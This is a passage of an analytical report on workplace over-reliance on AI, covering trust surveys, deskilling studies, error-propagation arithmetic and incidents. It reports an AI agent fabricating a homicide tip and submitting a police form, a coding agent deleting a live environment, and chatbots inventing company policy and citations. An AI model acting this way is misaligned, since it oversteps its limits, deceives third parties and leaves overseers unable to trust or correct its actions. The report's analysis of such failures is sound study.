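Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) replaced the answers to its question about trust in AI, which may explain part of the rise it reports. The company says more than 87 per cent of respondents had some trust in AI's outputs, up from 31 per cent the year before. The survey drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered the new question. Of these, 48 per cent said they trust AI when they can easily verify the output, and 16 per cent said they trust it only for low-risk tasks. The company counts both groups as trusting, but some of them might have chosen "distrust" in 2025.

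Only 23 per cent said they trust AI for many tasks, including 7 per cent who trust it with important decisions, while 12 per cent don't trust it for most tasks. These figures don't show whether distrust rose or fell after 2025. The share who view AI favourably is easier to compare across years. It fell from 72 per cent in 2024 to 60 per cent in 2025, then edged up to 62 per cent in 2026, so the decline seems to have stopped, though most of the loss remains.

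The respondents aren't typical of all programmers. Waters (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruited them in 2025 mainly through its own channels, which favours its most engaged users. The company also sells "verified" technical knowledge to firms that use AI, so it benefits if people think AI needs human sources.

Even so, the 2026 answers suggest that many developers trust AI for some tasks and not others, which is closer to calibrated trust than Daniel's blanket rejection is. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, where they can presumably judge the result. Only 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

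### Workslop and distrust of colleagues

Staff can also come to distrust the people who send them AI outputs. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) coined the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking. Their survey, by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab, covered 1,150 US desk workers in September 2025. About 40 per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

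Fortune (2025) reports an "invisible tax" of $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. At $186 a month for all 10,000 people, the total would come to over $22 million a year, but BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* explains that the $186 applies only to the 40 per cent who receive workslop.

Even the $9 million comes mostly from colleagues' bad work, not from AI. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, says in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that each case took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI. If cost is proportional to time, AI accounts for roughly $1.5 million of the total.

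The damage to working relationships may matter more. Fortune reports that about half of the respondents saw colleagues who sent workslop as less creative, capable or reliable, and a third told teammates about it. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) describes an engineer who resented his team so much for the bugs in their AI-written code that he left with two days' notice.

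A preprint, *Workslop*, reports similar results from 962 US desk workers and may draw on the same survey. About 38 per cent had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, and 53 per cent admitted to sending it. Workers were more likely to send it if they had high trust in AI, if their employers encouraged AI use, or if they had little say over how they used AI. An employee who relies too much on AI can therefore lead colleagues to distrust its outputs. If Ruth sends the credit committee enough unchecked drafts, its members may stop believing her summaries, including the ones she has checked.

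The committee may stop believing other analysts' summaries too. At the bank, one draft in ten has a serious error, and analysts who check find 60 per cent of the faulty ones. Serious errors therefore remain in 4 per cent of checked summaries, compared with 10 per cent of unchecked ones. If half of the summaries are checked and the committee can't tell which, it has to treat each one as having a 7 per cent chance of being wrong. It then trusts careful analysts too little and careless ones too much.

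An employee could say how she had used an AI tool and what she had checked, but others may then trust her less. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less and seemed less competent. Lockey and Gillespie report that 61 per cent of employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues had avoided revealing that they used AI.

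AI use may also make people less willing to ask colleagues for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), participants read descriptions of work done with or without a language model. Those who read about AI-assisted work were less inclined to ask colleagues for help afterwards, except when the AI was in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it. The experiment measured intentions, not behaviour. If the result holds in offices, staff who doubt an output may be less likely to ask a colleague about it, as many otherwise would.

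### Restoring trust after an error

Giving people some control over an algorithm seems to help. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Such control may help most with scores and rankings that staff otherwise have to accept or reject whole. Daniel can already edit his drafts freely. Editing can also give false comfort, since an analyst who rewrites the opening paragraph may feel that the summary is hers without having corrected the interest cover figure of 3.1.

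Training is associated with higher trust in AI, but the evidence doesn't show that training restores lost trust. In Deloitte's May–July edition, workers who had received hands-on training gave their employer's AI a trust score of 35, compared with 14 for those who hadn't, but keen users may have been more likely to get the training. Higher trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable enough to justify it, and these surveys didn't test the tools.

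The bank could show Daniel the tool's record, such as ten drafts that other analysts have checked, one of them faulty. By the earlier calculation, his estimate of the error rate should then fall from 32 to about 11 per cent, which is close to the truth. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in a model after seeing its record, so Daniel may notice the one faulty draft more than the nine sound ones. Showing him the analysts' own error rate alongside the tool's would probably help, though many of those participants saw such a comparison and still chose their own judgment over the model's.

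Making outputs easier to check might help more. Almost half of the developers in the 2026 survey said they trust AI when they can easily verify the output, and 93 per cent said it was at least somewhat important that AI cites its sources. If each ratio in a draft linked to the right line of the accounts, Daniel could check it in seconds and would need much less trust to find the tool worth using.

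### Using a tool without believing it

Many people keep using tools they distrust. In a 2025 survey of developers who use Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software, 88 per cent used AI tools at least monthly and 45 per cent distrusted the output. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 33 per cent used the tools monthly despite distrusting them. Among developers generally, use rose from 62 to 79 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while trust fell.

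Workers who doubt an AI tool have more reason to check its outputs, but often not enough. In the earlier example, a worker who bears a tenth of the loss has a selfish reason to check only if she thinks more than 13 per cent of outputs are wrong. If she thinks 10 per cent are wrong, five times the true rate, she has serious doubts about the tool but still no selfish reason to check.

An employee who distrusts the tool may not be free to avoid it. Niederhoffer and colleagues found that 41 per cent of employees had leaders who encouraged them to use AI but gave no detailed instructions, and one company president described the message as "use it everywhere every day". An employee under that pressure can satisfy her manager by sending on drafts she doesn't believe.

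People who distrust a tool in general also don't know where to look for its errors. An analyst who knows that the tool mixes up years can check every ratio in a few minutes, while one who thinks that anything might be wrong has to check the whole draft or risk missing a mistake. Daniel avoids the problem by writing his own summaries, but he doesn't have anyone check those. If he uses last year's profit by mistake, he has already thrown away the AI draft that might have shown him the right figure.

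## How an organisation stops understanding its AI outputs

Suppose in late March the credit committee asks why a summary Ruth signed in January listed the packaging company's interest cover as 3.1. The bank could look up how the tool produced the figure, have an analyst who understands interest cover check it against the accounts, or compare it with a figure worked out without the tool. After a few years of using AI, a bank may be unable to do any of these. It may have kept no records, its analysts may have forgotten how to judge a ratio or never learned, and it may have shut down the process that used to produce the ratios.

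Each of these abilities can partly make up for the loss of another. Ruth can find this year's profit in the accounts without knowing which model wrote the draft. But a bank that still has one way to catch an error may not notice that it has lost the others.

### Reconstructing one output

Ruth signed the summary on 14 January, and three routine changes followed. On 3 February the developer replaced the model with a newer version. On 20 February the bank's technology team rewrote the prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends to the model with every set of accounts. On 10 March the packaging company sent in corrected accounts, and an assistant saved them over the old file.

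When the committee asks about the 3.1, a technician runs the summary again and gets 2.1, which is correct, but the rerun doesn't show why the tool first gave 3.1. The new model may read tables better, the new prompt may specify current-year figures, or the corrected accounts may have a clearer layout. If the layout alone made the difference, the tool will keep mixing up years for every customer whose accounts are laid out like the old ones.

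To find the cause, the technician would have to bring back the old model, prompt and accounts one at a time. He would also have to run each combination several times, because a language model can answer the same request differently. He can do this only if the bank saved:

- the exact model version, its settings, and the date and time of the request
- the whole prompt, including standing instructions that Ruth never saw and anything she typed herself
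- the accounts as they stood on 14 January, and the text that the software extracted from them
- anything else the model looked up, and any calculations it ran
- the draft as the model wrote it, before Ruth's edits
- what Ruth checked, what she changed and when she signed.

Even that may not be enough, because the developer may have withdrawn the January model. The saved draft and accounts would still show that the tool had used last year's profit, but not why.

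Reconstruction is harder still where staff write their own prompts. Fast Company Middle East points out that people who prompt AI in different ways produce work of uneven quality that is harder to track or review. In the same article, Mike Krieger, who has served as chief product officer of the AI developer Anthropic, says the company turns instructions that work into shared, version-controlled "Skills", which make the work "consistent, auditable, and reproducible". Version control can show which instructions an employee used, but the model and the data can still change, so "reproducible" is probably an overstatement.

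Without records, an error also takes longer to correct. Suppose the fault affected only the 40 summaries that the tool wrote with one combination of model and prompt. Analysts could recheck those in about 47 hours, at seventy minutes each. If nobody knows which 40, the bank has to recheck all 200 of the quarter's summaries, which takes about 233 hours.

The bank's error rate also becomes hard to interpret. If serious errors appear in 4 of 100 summaries from the old version of the tool and 16 of 100 from the new one, the quarterly rate is 10 per cent, which is wrong for both versions. An analyst who relies on that figure will check the newer summaries too little.

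### Doctors on their days without AI

A bank with perfect records still needs people who can tell a good summary from a bad one. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken such abilities comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

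The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

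Much else changed at the clinics at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the study had no data on how long each search took. The fall was largest at the clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, as would be expected if those rates were partly due to luck. The fall was about 15 points among the five female doctors and 3 among the 14 men, and nobody has explained the difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

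In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
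|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI improved the inexperienced doctors' results while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's results differed reliably from its starting level, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The trial can't rule out a loss among the experienced doctors, because its confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23 per cent to a rise to about 31 per cent. The experienced doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it didn't improve their results.

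Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss might be temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and the better doctors improved. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but doctors can improve over three years for many reasons.

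The Polish result may have more to do with attention than skill. A doctor who has searched for growths for 28 years is unlikely to forget how in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when working without it. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal from a single study whose design allows other explanations, and that seems about right.

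### Skills that people never learn

Ruth calculated interest cover by hand for years before the bank bought its tool. A trainee who joins now may only ever edit drafts, and so have no such skill to lose. In January 2026 Anthropic published an experiment by Shen and Tamkin on the effects of learning something new with AI.

The experiment involved 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could write the correct code at any time. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

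The engineers who used AI scored 50 per cent on average, and those who coded by hand scored 67. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill people need to check what AI writes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The hand coders ran into more errors, and the researchers suspect they learned from fixing them.

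Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers relied on it to write or debug their code, and the average scores for their three patterns of use ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. Another twelve asked it to explain its code or asked only about concepts, and the averages for their patterns ranged from 65 to 86 per cent, roughly as good as coding by hand or better. But the 86 per cent is the average of just two people. The engineers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners.

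The quiz came minutes after the task, so it measured what people had picked up in half an hour, not what they would know after a year in the job. It also can't show whether they would have needed that knowledge. Longer studies are hard to interpret for other reasons. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that students score much higher on assignments done with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of AI.

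*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a paper for CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

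The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. But on the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and the whole decline came from fabricated items.

This is thin evidence that AI does lasting damage to people's ability to detect misinformation, although the paper's abstract presents it as a sign that AI may ultimately do so. At the start of the last session, before people had talked to the chatbot that day, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, and that difference could be chance. Something within the sessions seems to have lowered accuracy, perhaps tiredness or a habit of waiting for the chatbot's verdict. The study had no group that judged the news without AI, so boredom by the third round could also explain why people got worse.

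The researchers had also removed the items the chatbot got wrong in testing, so agreeing with it was sensible. Participants agreed more often as the weeks went by, but they didn't learn to do the job themselves, and 18 of them came to believe the chatbot was teaching them. A trainee at the bank could come to believe the same after a year of reading good drafts.

### Advice that radiologists couldn't question

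Skilled people can also struggle to judge an output if they can't find out what it is based on. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) draws on ten months spent watching 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital in 2019. One department looked for lung cancer, one looked for breast cancer, and one estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. All three had AI tools that gave answers without reasons, and radiologists were supposed to form their own view before looking at the AI's answer.

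In all three departments, the AI's results differed from the radiologists' judgements in most of the cases the researchers observed. One breast radiologist couldn't see why the tool had marked certain specks of calcium and not others that looked identical to her. In bone-age reports, where the tool filled in its estimate automatically, radiologists wondered whether they or the software had got it wrong.

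Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their diagnoses. They didn't understand the tool any better than their colleagues did, but they examined each spot it had marked. They zoomed in, scrolled through the layers of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. Sometimes they added the AI's finding to their own, and sometimes they overruled it and felt surer of their diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "interrogating" the AI.

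The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. They had over 100 patients a day and less than three minutes for each, and years of unexplained false alarms had convinced many of them that the tool was just another step. Dismissing the marks quickly may have been reasonable given so little time, though it resembles algorithm aversion.

Nobody could tell whether the radiologists were right to dismiss the AI's marks, because the hospital lacked full information about what later happened to the patients. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague then judged the area benign. The AI may have been right not to mark it, but only the woman's later health could confirm that.

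The study covers one hospital and tools that are now at least seven years old, but the contrast between the departments is useful because the software was equally opaque in all of them. The lung radiologists had detailed scans to go back to and thought the extra time worthwhile. Ruth can likewise go back to the accounts if she has seventy minutes. The radiologists had it easier than she does in one respect, because their tools stayed the same throughout the study. American regulators don't let vendors change an approved medical AI system without getting approval for the new version.

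### What explanations add

An explanation can help people judge AI advice if they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors should be able to understand how an AI model reached its recommendation, so that they can decide whether to change their own minds. But Rani and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes make people defer more, because the output looks more authoritative.

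An explanation improves judgment only if it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are right, and analysts accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. They accept 72 right drafts and reject 4 wrong ones, so they make 76 correct decisions. Now the tool adds explanations that sound equally convincing in every draft, and both acceptance rates rise by ten percentage points. The analysts accept 81 right drafts and reject 3 wrong ones, so they make 84 correct decisions, although they catch fewer wrong drafts.

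The analysts do better overall with explanations only because they accept more drafts, good and bad, from a tool that is usually right. They are no better at telling good drafts from bad ones, and they now let through seven errors instead of six. The bank might wrongly conclude that the explanations have improved their judgment, when a memo telling them to trust the tool more could have had the same effect.

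Some explanations do help, and Fok and Weld argue that these are the ones that let people verify the answer. If Ruth's draft says that interest cover is comfortable because the company has stable margins, she has nothing to look up. If it says that the tool divided £930,000 by £300,000, the explanation is just as wrong, but she can find both numbers in the accounts and see that they come from different years.

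She still has to know that both figures should come from the same year. A radiology study quoted by the vendor RT Medical suggests that explanations help readers who can appraise them critically. So explanations are a poor substitute for skill, and a trainee who has never calculated interest cover may find even the second explanation reassuring.

### Supervising AI with the skills it replaces

Anthropic (2025) calls this problem the "paradox of supervision" in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Using Claude, its AI model, well means supervising it, and supervising it takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of their work with Claude Code, its programming tool.

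The engineers said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They mostly had to check the rest. One security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

Several employees worried about losing the experience that comes from solving problems by hand. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug this way reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude can go straight to the bug, so the engineer misses that learning. Junior staff may also learn less from senior colleagues. One employee said they now took 80 to 90 per cent of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior people asked for help less often,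 though he thought they got better answers and learned faster.

Staff stepped in less often between February and August 2025. In an average session, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also became somewhat harder.

Some engineers at Anthropic were not worried about losing skills. One admitted to losing some but thought they would come back if needed. Another objected that people who worry about "getting rusty" assume programming will return to how it was before AI. That is a good argument about writing code, since few programmers today can manage a computer's memory by hand and most never have to. It is weaker for checking code, because someone has to judge the code until the company fully delegates the work. If AI becomes reliable enough to need no checking, the paradox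 goes away.

The study relied on what people said about themselves and didn't test their skills. The survey was not anonymous, and the keenest users may have been the most likely to answer. The models they used are also long out of date. Even so, the respondents know the technology unusually well and have little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. Some of them now do an occasional task without Claude to maintain their skills.

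Fading skill can also lead people to stop checking. In the earlier example, a $4 check was worthwhile only for a worker who would find more than 40 per cent of errors. If the share she finds falls from 60 per cent to 35, she has good reason to stop. She then gets even less practice, and her skill may fade further.

### Nothing left to compare with

The Polish clinics show how a firm can misjudge its AI if it has no measurements from before the AI arrived. In the three months after the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI and 22.4 per cent of those without it. A clinic that only started measuring then would conclude that AI improved detection by about three percentage points. But the rate before AI was 28.4 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, examinations with AI were not reliably better or worse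 than those from before it arrived.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefits if doctors in the comparison group do worse than they used to. Such a decline could explain part of the measured benefit, but probably not all of it. In one trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, and a fall of six points in the comparison group would account for less than half of that increase.

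Ruth's bank has the same difficulty. It knows that one draft in ten contains a serious error, but nobody counted the errors in the summaries that analysts wrote before the tool arrived. If 15 per cent of the old summaries were faulty, the drafts are an improvement even unchecked. If only 3 per cent were, the bank has made its summaries worse. Even the drafts that analysts check are then no better than the old summaries, because 4 per cent of them are still faulty.

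A Swedish trial of AI for breast screening avoided this problem. Sánchez reports that the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or the standard process, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard process. It did not increase false alarms, and it reduced reading work by 44 per cent. The organisers could be confident in the AI because they had kept the old process running beside it, whereas the breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched could judge their AI only by their own impressions.

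An independent figure also helps staff catch an error in a single case. Before the tool arrived, Ruth would have calculated the interest cover herself as 2.1, and would have noticed at once if a draft said 3.1. Now the draft contains the only interest cover figure in the file, so there is nothing to check it against.

Daniel still writes his own summaries, so his are the bank's only figures that don't start from an AI draft. If the bank kept the drafts he deletes and compared them with his versions, it could estimate how often he and the tool each make mistakes. But his manager is more likely to tell him to start using the tool. A second AI tool would be a less useful comparison than Daniel because it might misread the same table, especially if both tools run on the same model.

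## How unchecked errors reach operations and customers

If a bank can't tell good summaries from bad ones, some of the bad ones become loans. The number of wrong outputs that get past a firm's reviewers depends on four things:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked × catch rate).

The part in brackets is the share of wrong outputs that get through. The formula assumes that staff pick outputs to check at random, correct every error they find and act on everything else. For Ruth's bank, it gives 200 × 10% × (1 − 50% × 60%) = 14 escaped errors, the same as before.

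The table applies the formula to a firm with 10,000 outputs, again with a catch rate of 60 per cent.

| | Wrong outputs | Share checked | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool, 2% wrong | 200 | Half | 60 | 140 |
| Better tool, 0.5% wrong | 50 | A tenth | 3 | 47 |
| Better tool after a faulty update, 5% wrong | 500 | A tenth | 30 | 470 |
| The same update with the old checking | 500 | Half | 150 | 350 |

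With the better tool, the firm does a fifth as many checks and lets through a third as many errors, so it looks safer. Checking less may even have been the right decision, because it saves $16,000 at $4 a check. If the firm had kept checking half of the outputs, 35 errors would have escaped instead of 47, and the 12 extra errors cost only $6,000 at $500 each.

After the faulty update, the lighter checking misses 120 more errors than the old checking would have, which costs $60,000. It still saves the firm money over time unless nearly a fifth of the firm's outputs come from a faulty version of the tool.

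That calculation leaves out how long the fault lasts. Lighter checking lets a larger share of errors through and also gives a fault more time to do damage. Suppose a manager investigates once reviewers have caught five errors in quick succession. If reviewers check half of the outputs, they will catch five errors after about 330 outputs, by which time 12 will have escaped. If they check a tenth, it will take about 1,670 outputs, and 78 errors will have escaped.

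### Why shared errors don't average out

When fifty analysts write summaries by hand, their mistakes mostly have different causes. One analyst misreads a date and another copies a figure from the wrong line. If all fifty use the same tool, a fault in it can affect every summary where the same conditions arise.

When errors share a cause, their number is much less predictable. If errors are independent and 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, most batches of 10,000 will contain between about 170 and 230 wrong outputs. If instead all the errors come from a fault that appears in one batch in fifty and spoils every output in it, the average is still 200 per batch, but the firm gets 49 clean batches and then one with 10,000 errors. Real faults usually fall between these extremes. A firm that has seen only clean batches will have little idea how many errors to expect in later ones.

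Errors can also do harm even when they cancel out on average. A tool that uses last year's profit will overstate interest cover for companies whose profits are falling, such as Ruth's packaging company, and understate it for those whose profits are rising. The average ratio across all applicants might look about right, but the bank would approve too many declining companies and turn away too many growing ones.

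The same thing can happen across firms that rent the same model. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one in 8,000 creditworthy people who apply to all three will be rejected every time. If the banks all use one model and it wrongly rejects the same people at each bank, the figure is one in 20.

### When one output feeds the next task

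A colleague may use the incorrect interest cover of 3.1 in Ruth's summary to set the interest rate on the loan, and the bank's risk team may copy it into a database. Next year the tool may read the old summary when it drafts the new one. Anyone who checks the pricing memo against the summary will find that the figures agree, because both contain the same error.

Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of five steps introduces an error 2 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the errors, nearly 10 per cent of the final outputs will contain one. A check at the last step will find few of these unless the reviewer goes back to the original accounts.

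A chain like this contributed to an incident at Amazon in March 2026. Amazon says an AI tool gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and the engineer followed it. The engineer could have checked the advice against a more current source, and whoever maintained the wiki could have updated it. Chatbot advice drawn from an old wiki page can look new, so a person may miss the date they might have noticed on the page itself.

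*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week. In one of them, shoppers could not check out or see their account details or product prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

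Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. It also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, although The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes three months of stricter reviews and extra approvals for critical code.

The damage from the AI error is unknown. The Safety Mag gives reported losses of 120,000 orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March. But Amazon hasn't said which incident involved the wiki, so we can't safely attribute either loss to bad AI advice.

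Amazon had a similar dispute over an outage in December 2025. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. In its reply, the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

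The argument over whether to blame AI or the user is partly about labels. Over-reliance always involves a person who acted on the output, so a company can nearly always call it user error. Amazon says the cause of the March incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of an engineer following an AI tool's bad advice. Its point that its systems let one mistake spread too far is better, because stricter limits on what one engineer or agent can change would have reduced the damage regardless of where the advice came from. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

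### Invented sources in a government report

In the best-documented consulting case, errors that were easy to check still reached the client. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations signed a contract with Deloitte worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte was to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

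Deloitte's team should have looked up the sources before delivering the report, and the department could have done so before publishing it. Instead, Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, flagged the problem (Newsday, 2025).

Deloitte's corrected version appeared on the department's website in October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, report that Deloitte deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. In the new version, Deloitte also disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. It refunded just over A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the contract's value.

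Checking the references in Deloitte's report would have cost much less than the refund. If there were 200 references and each took five minutes to look up, a checker paid A$300 an hour would have cost A$5,000. Avoiding the refund alone would justify that expense if the chance of finding invented sources were above about 5 per cent, and the damage to Deloitte's reputation lowers the threshold further.

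Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations, and the department said the substance of the review stood. That may be true, since writers often reach a conclusion first and look for references afterwards. But readers can't check a claim against a paper that doesn't exist, and anyone who discovers that a cited paper doesn't exist has good reason to doubt the claims around it.

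Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. This advice is sensible but may not go far enough, because interns have usually seen the papers they cite. A reviewer who follows it may check whether a paper supports a claim but not whether the paper exists. Deloitte soon faced a similar case over a report for a government in Canada, according to Fortune (2025). Lawyers have also filed court documents with invented citations.

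### A false tip to the police

An AI agent can act on its own output before a person has read it. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for submitting information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and submitted it.

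Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Someone writing those instructions may have thought that "destructive" covered a false murder tip.

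Nobody reviewed the model's actions before they took effect, so every error got through. Anthropic's test logs recorded the model's false tip, but the company found it only on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had known nothing about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable".

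Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases the company found, including this one, as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, though more because of a spam filter than any check by Anthropic. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work or sent the police after an innocent person.

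Anthropic was at least able to use its logs to find the error and tell the police. Many firms that use agents may not keep such records. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. The cutoff prevents these tests from producing more false tips, but presumably makes them less realistic.

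### Chatbots that invent company policy

A customer-service chatbot also sends out answers without review, and the person who relies on them is outside the firm. In the most famous case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

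Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which ruled in February 2024. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot may not have used a language model at all, so the case is poor evidence of how often current chatbots make things up.

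In April 2025, a support chatbot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, told a customer about a policy that didn't exist. Some users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed the company's support address, the chatbot replied under the name "Sam" that a new policy limited each subscription to one device.

The user posted the reply online, and other customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then apologised publicly and explained that users could use several computers. The company later said it would label AI replies to support emails.

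Moffatt could have found the right policy on Air Canada's website. Cursor's users would have found the error harder to spot, because a software fault was logging them out and the chatbot's invented rule was a plausible explanation. Cursor's staff could have corrected the answer in seconds, but they had no reason to look at it until customers complained.

Neither case shows how common such errors are. Most customers who get a wrong answer probably never find out, or don't think a few dollars are worth a dispute. Air Canada's direct payment was only C$812, but if a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 10,000 customers and they all claimed that amount and won, it could cost the airline more than C$8 million.

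### How customers judge a company after an error

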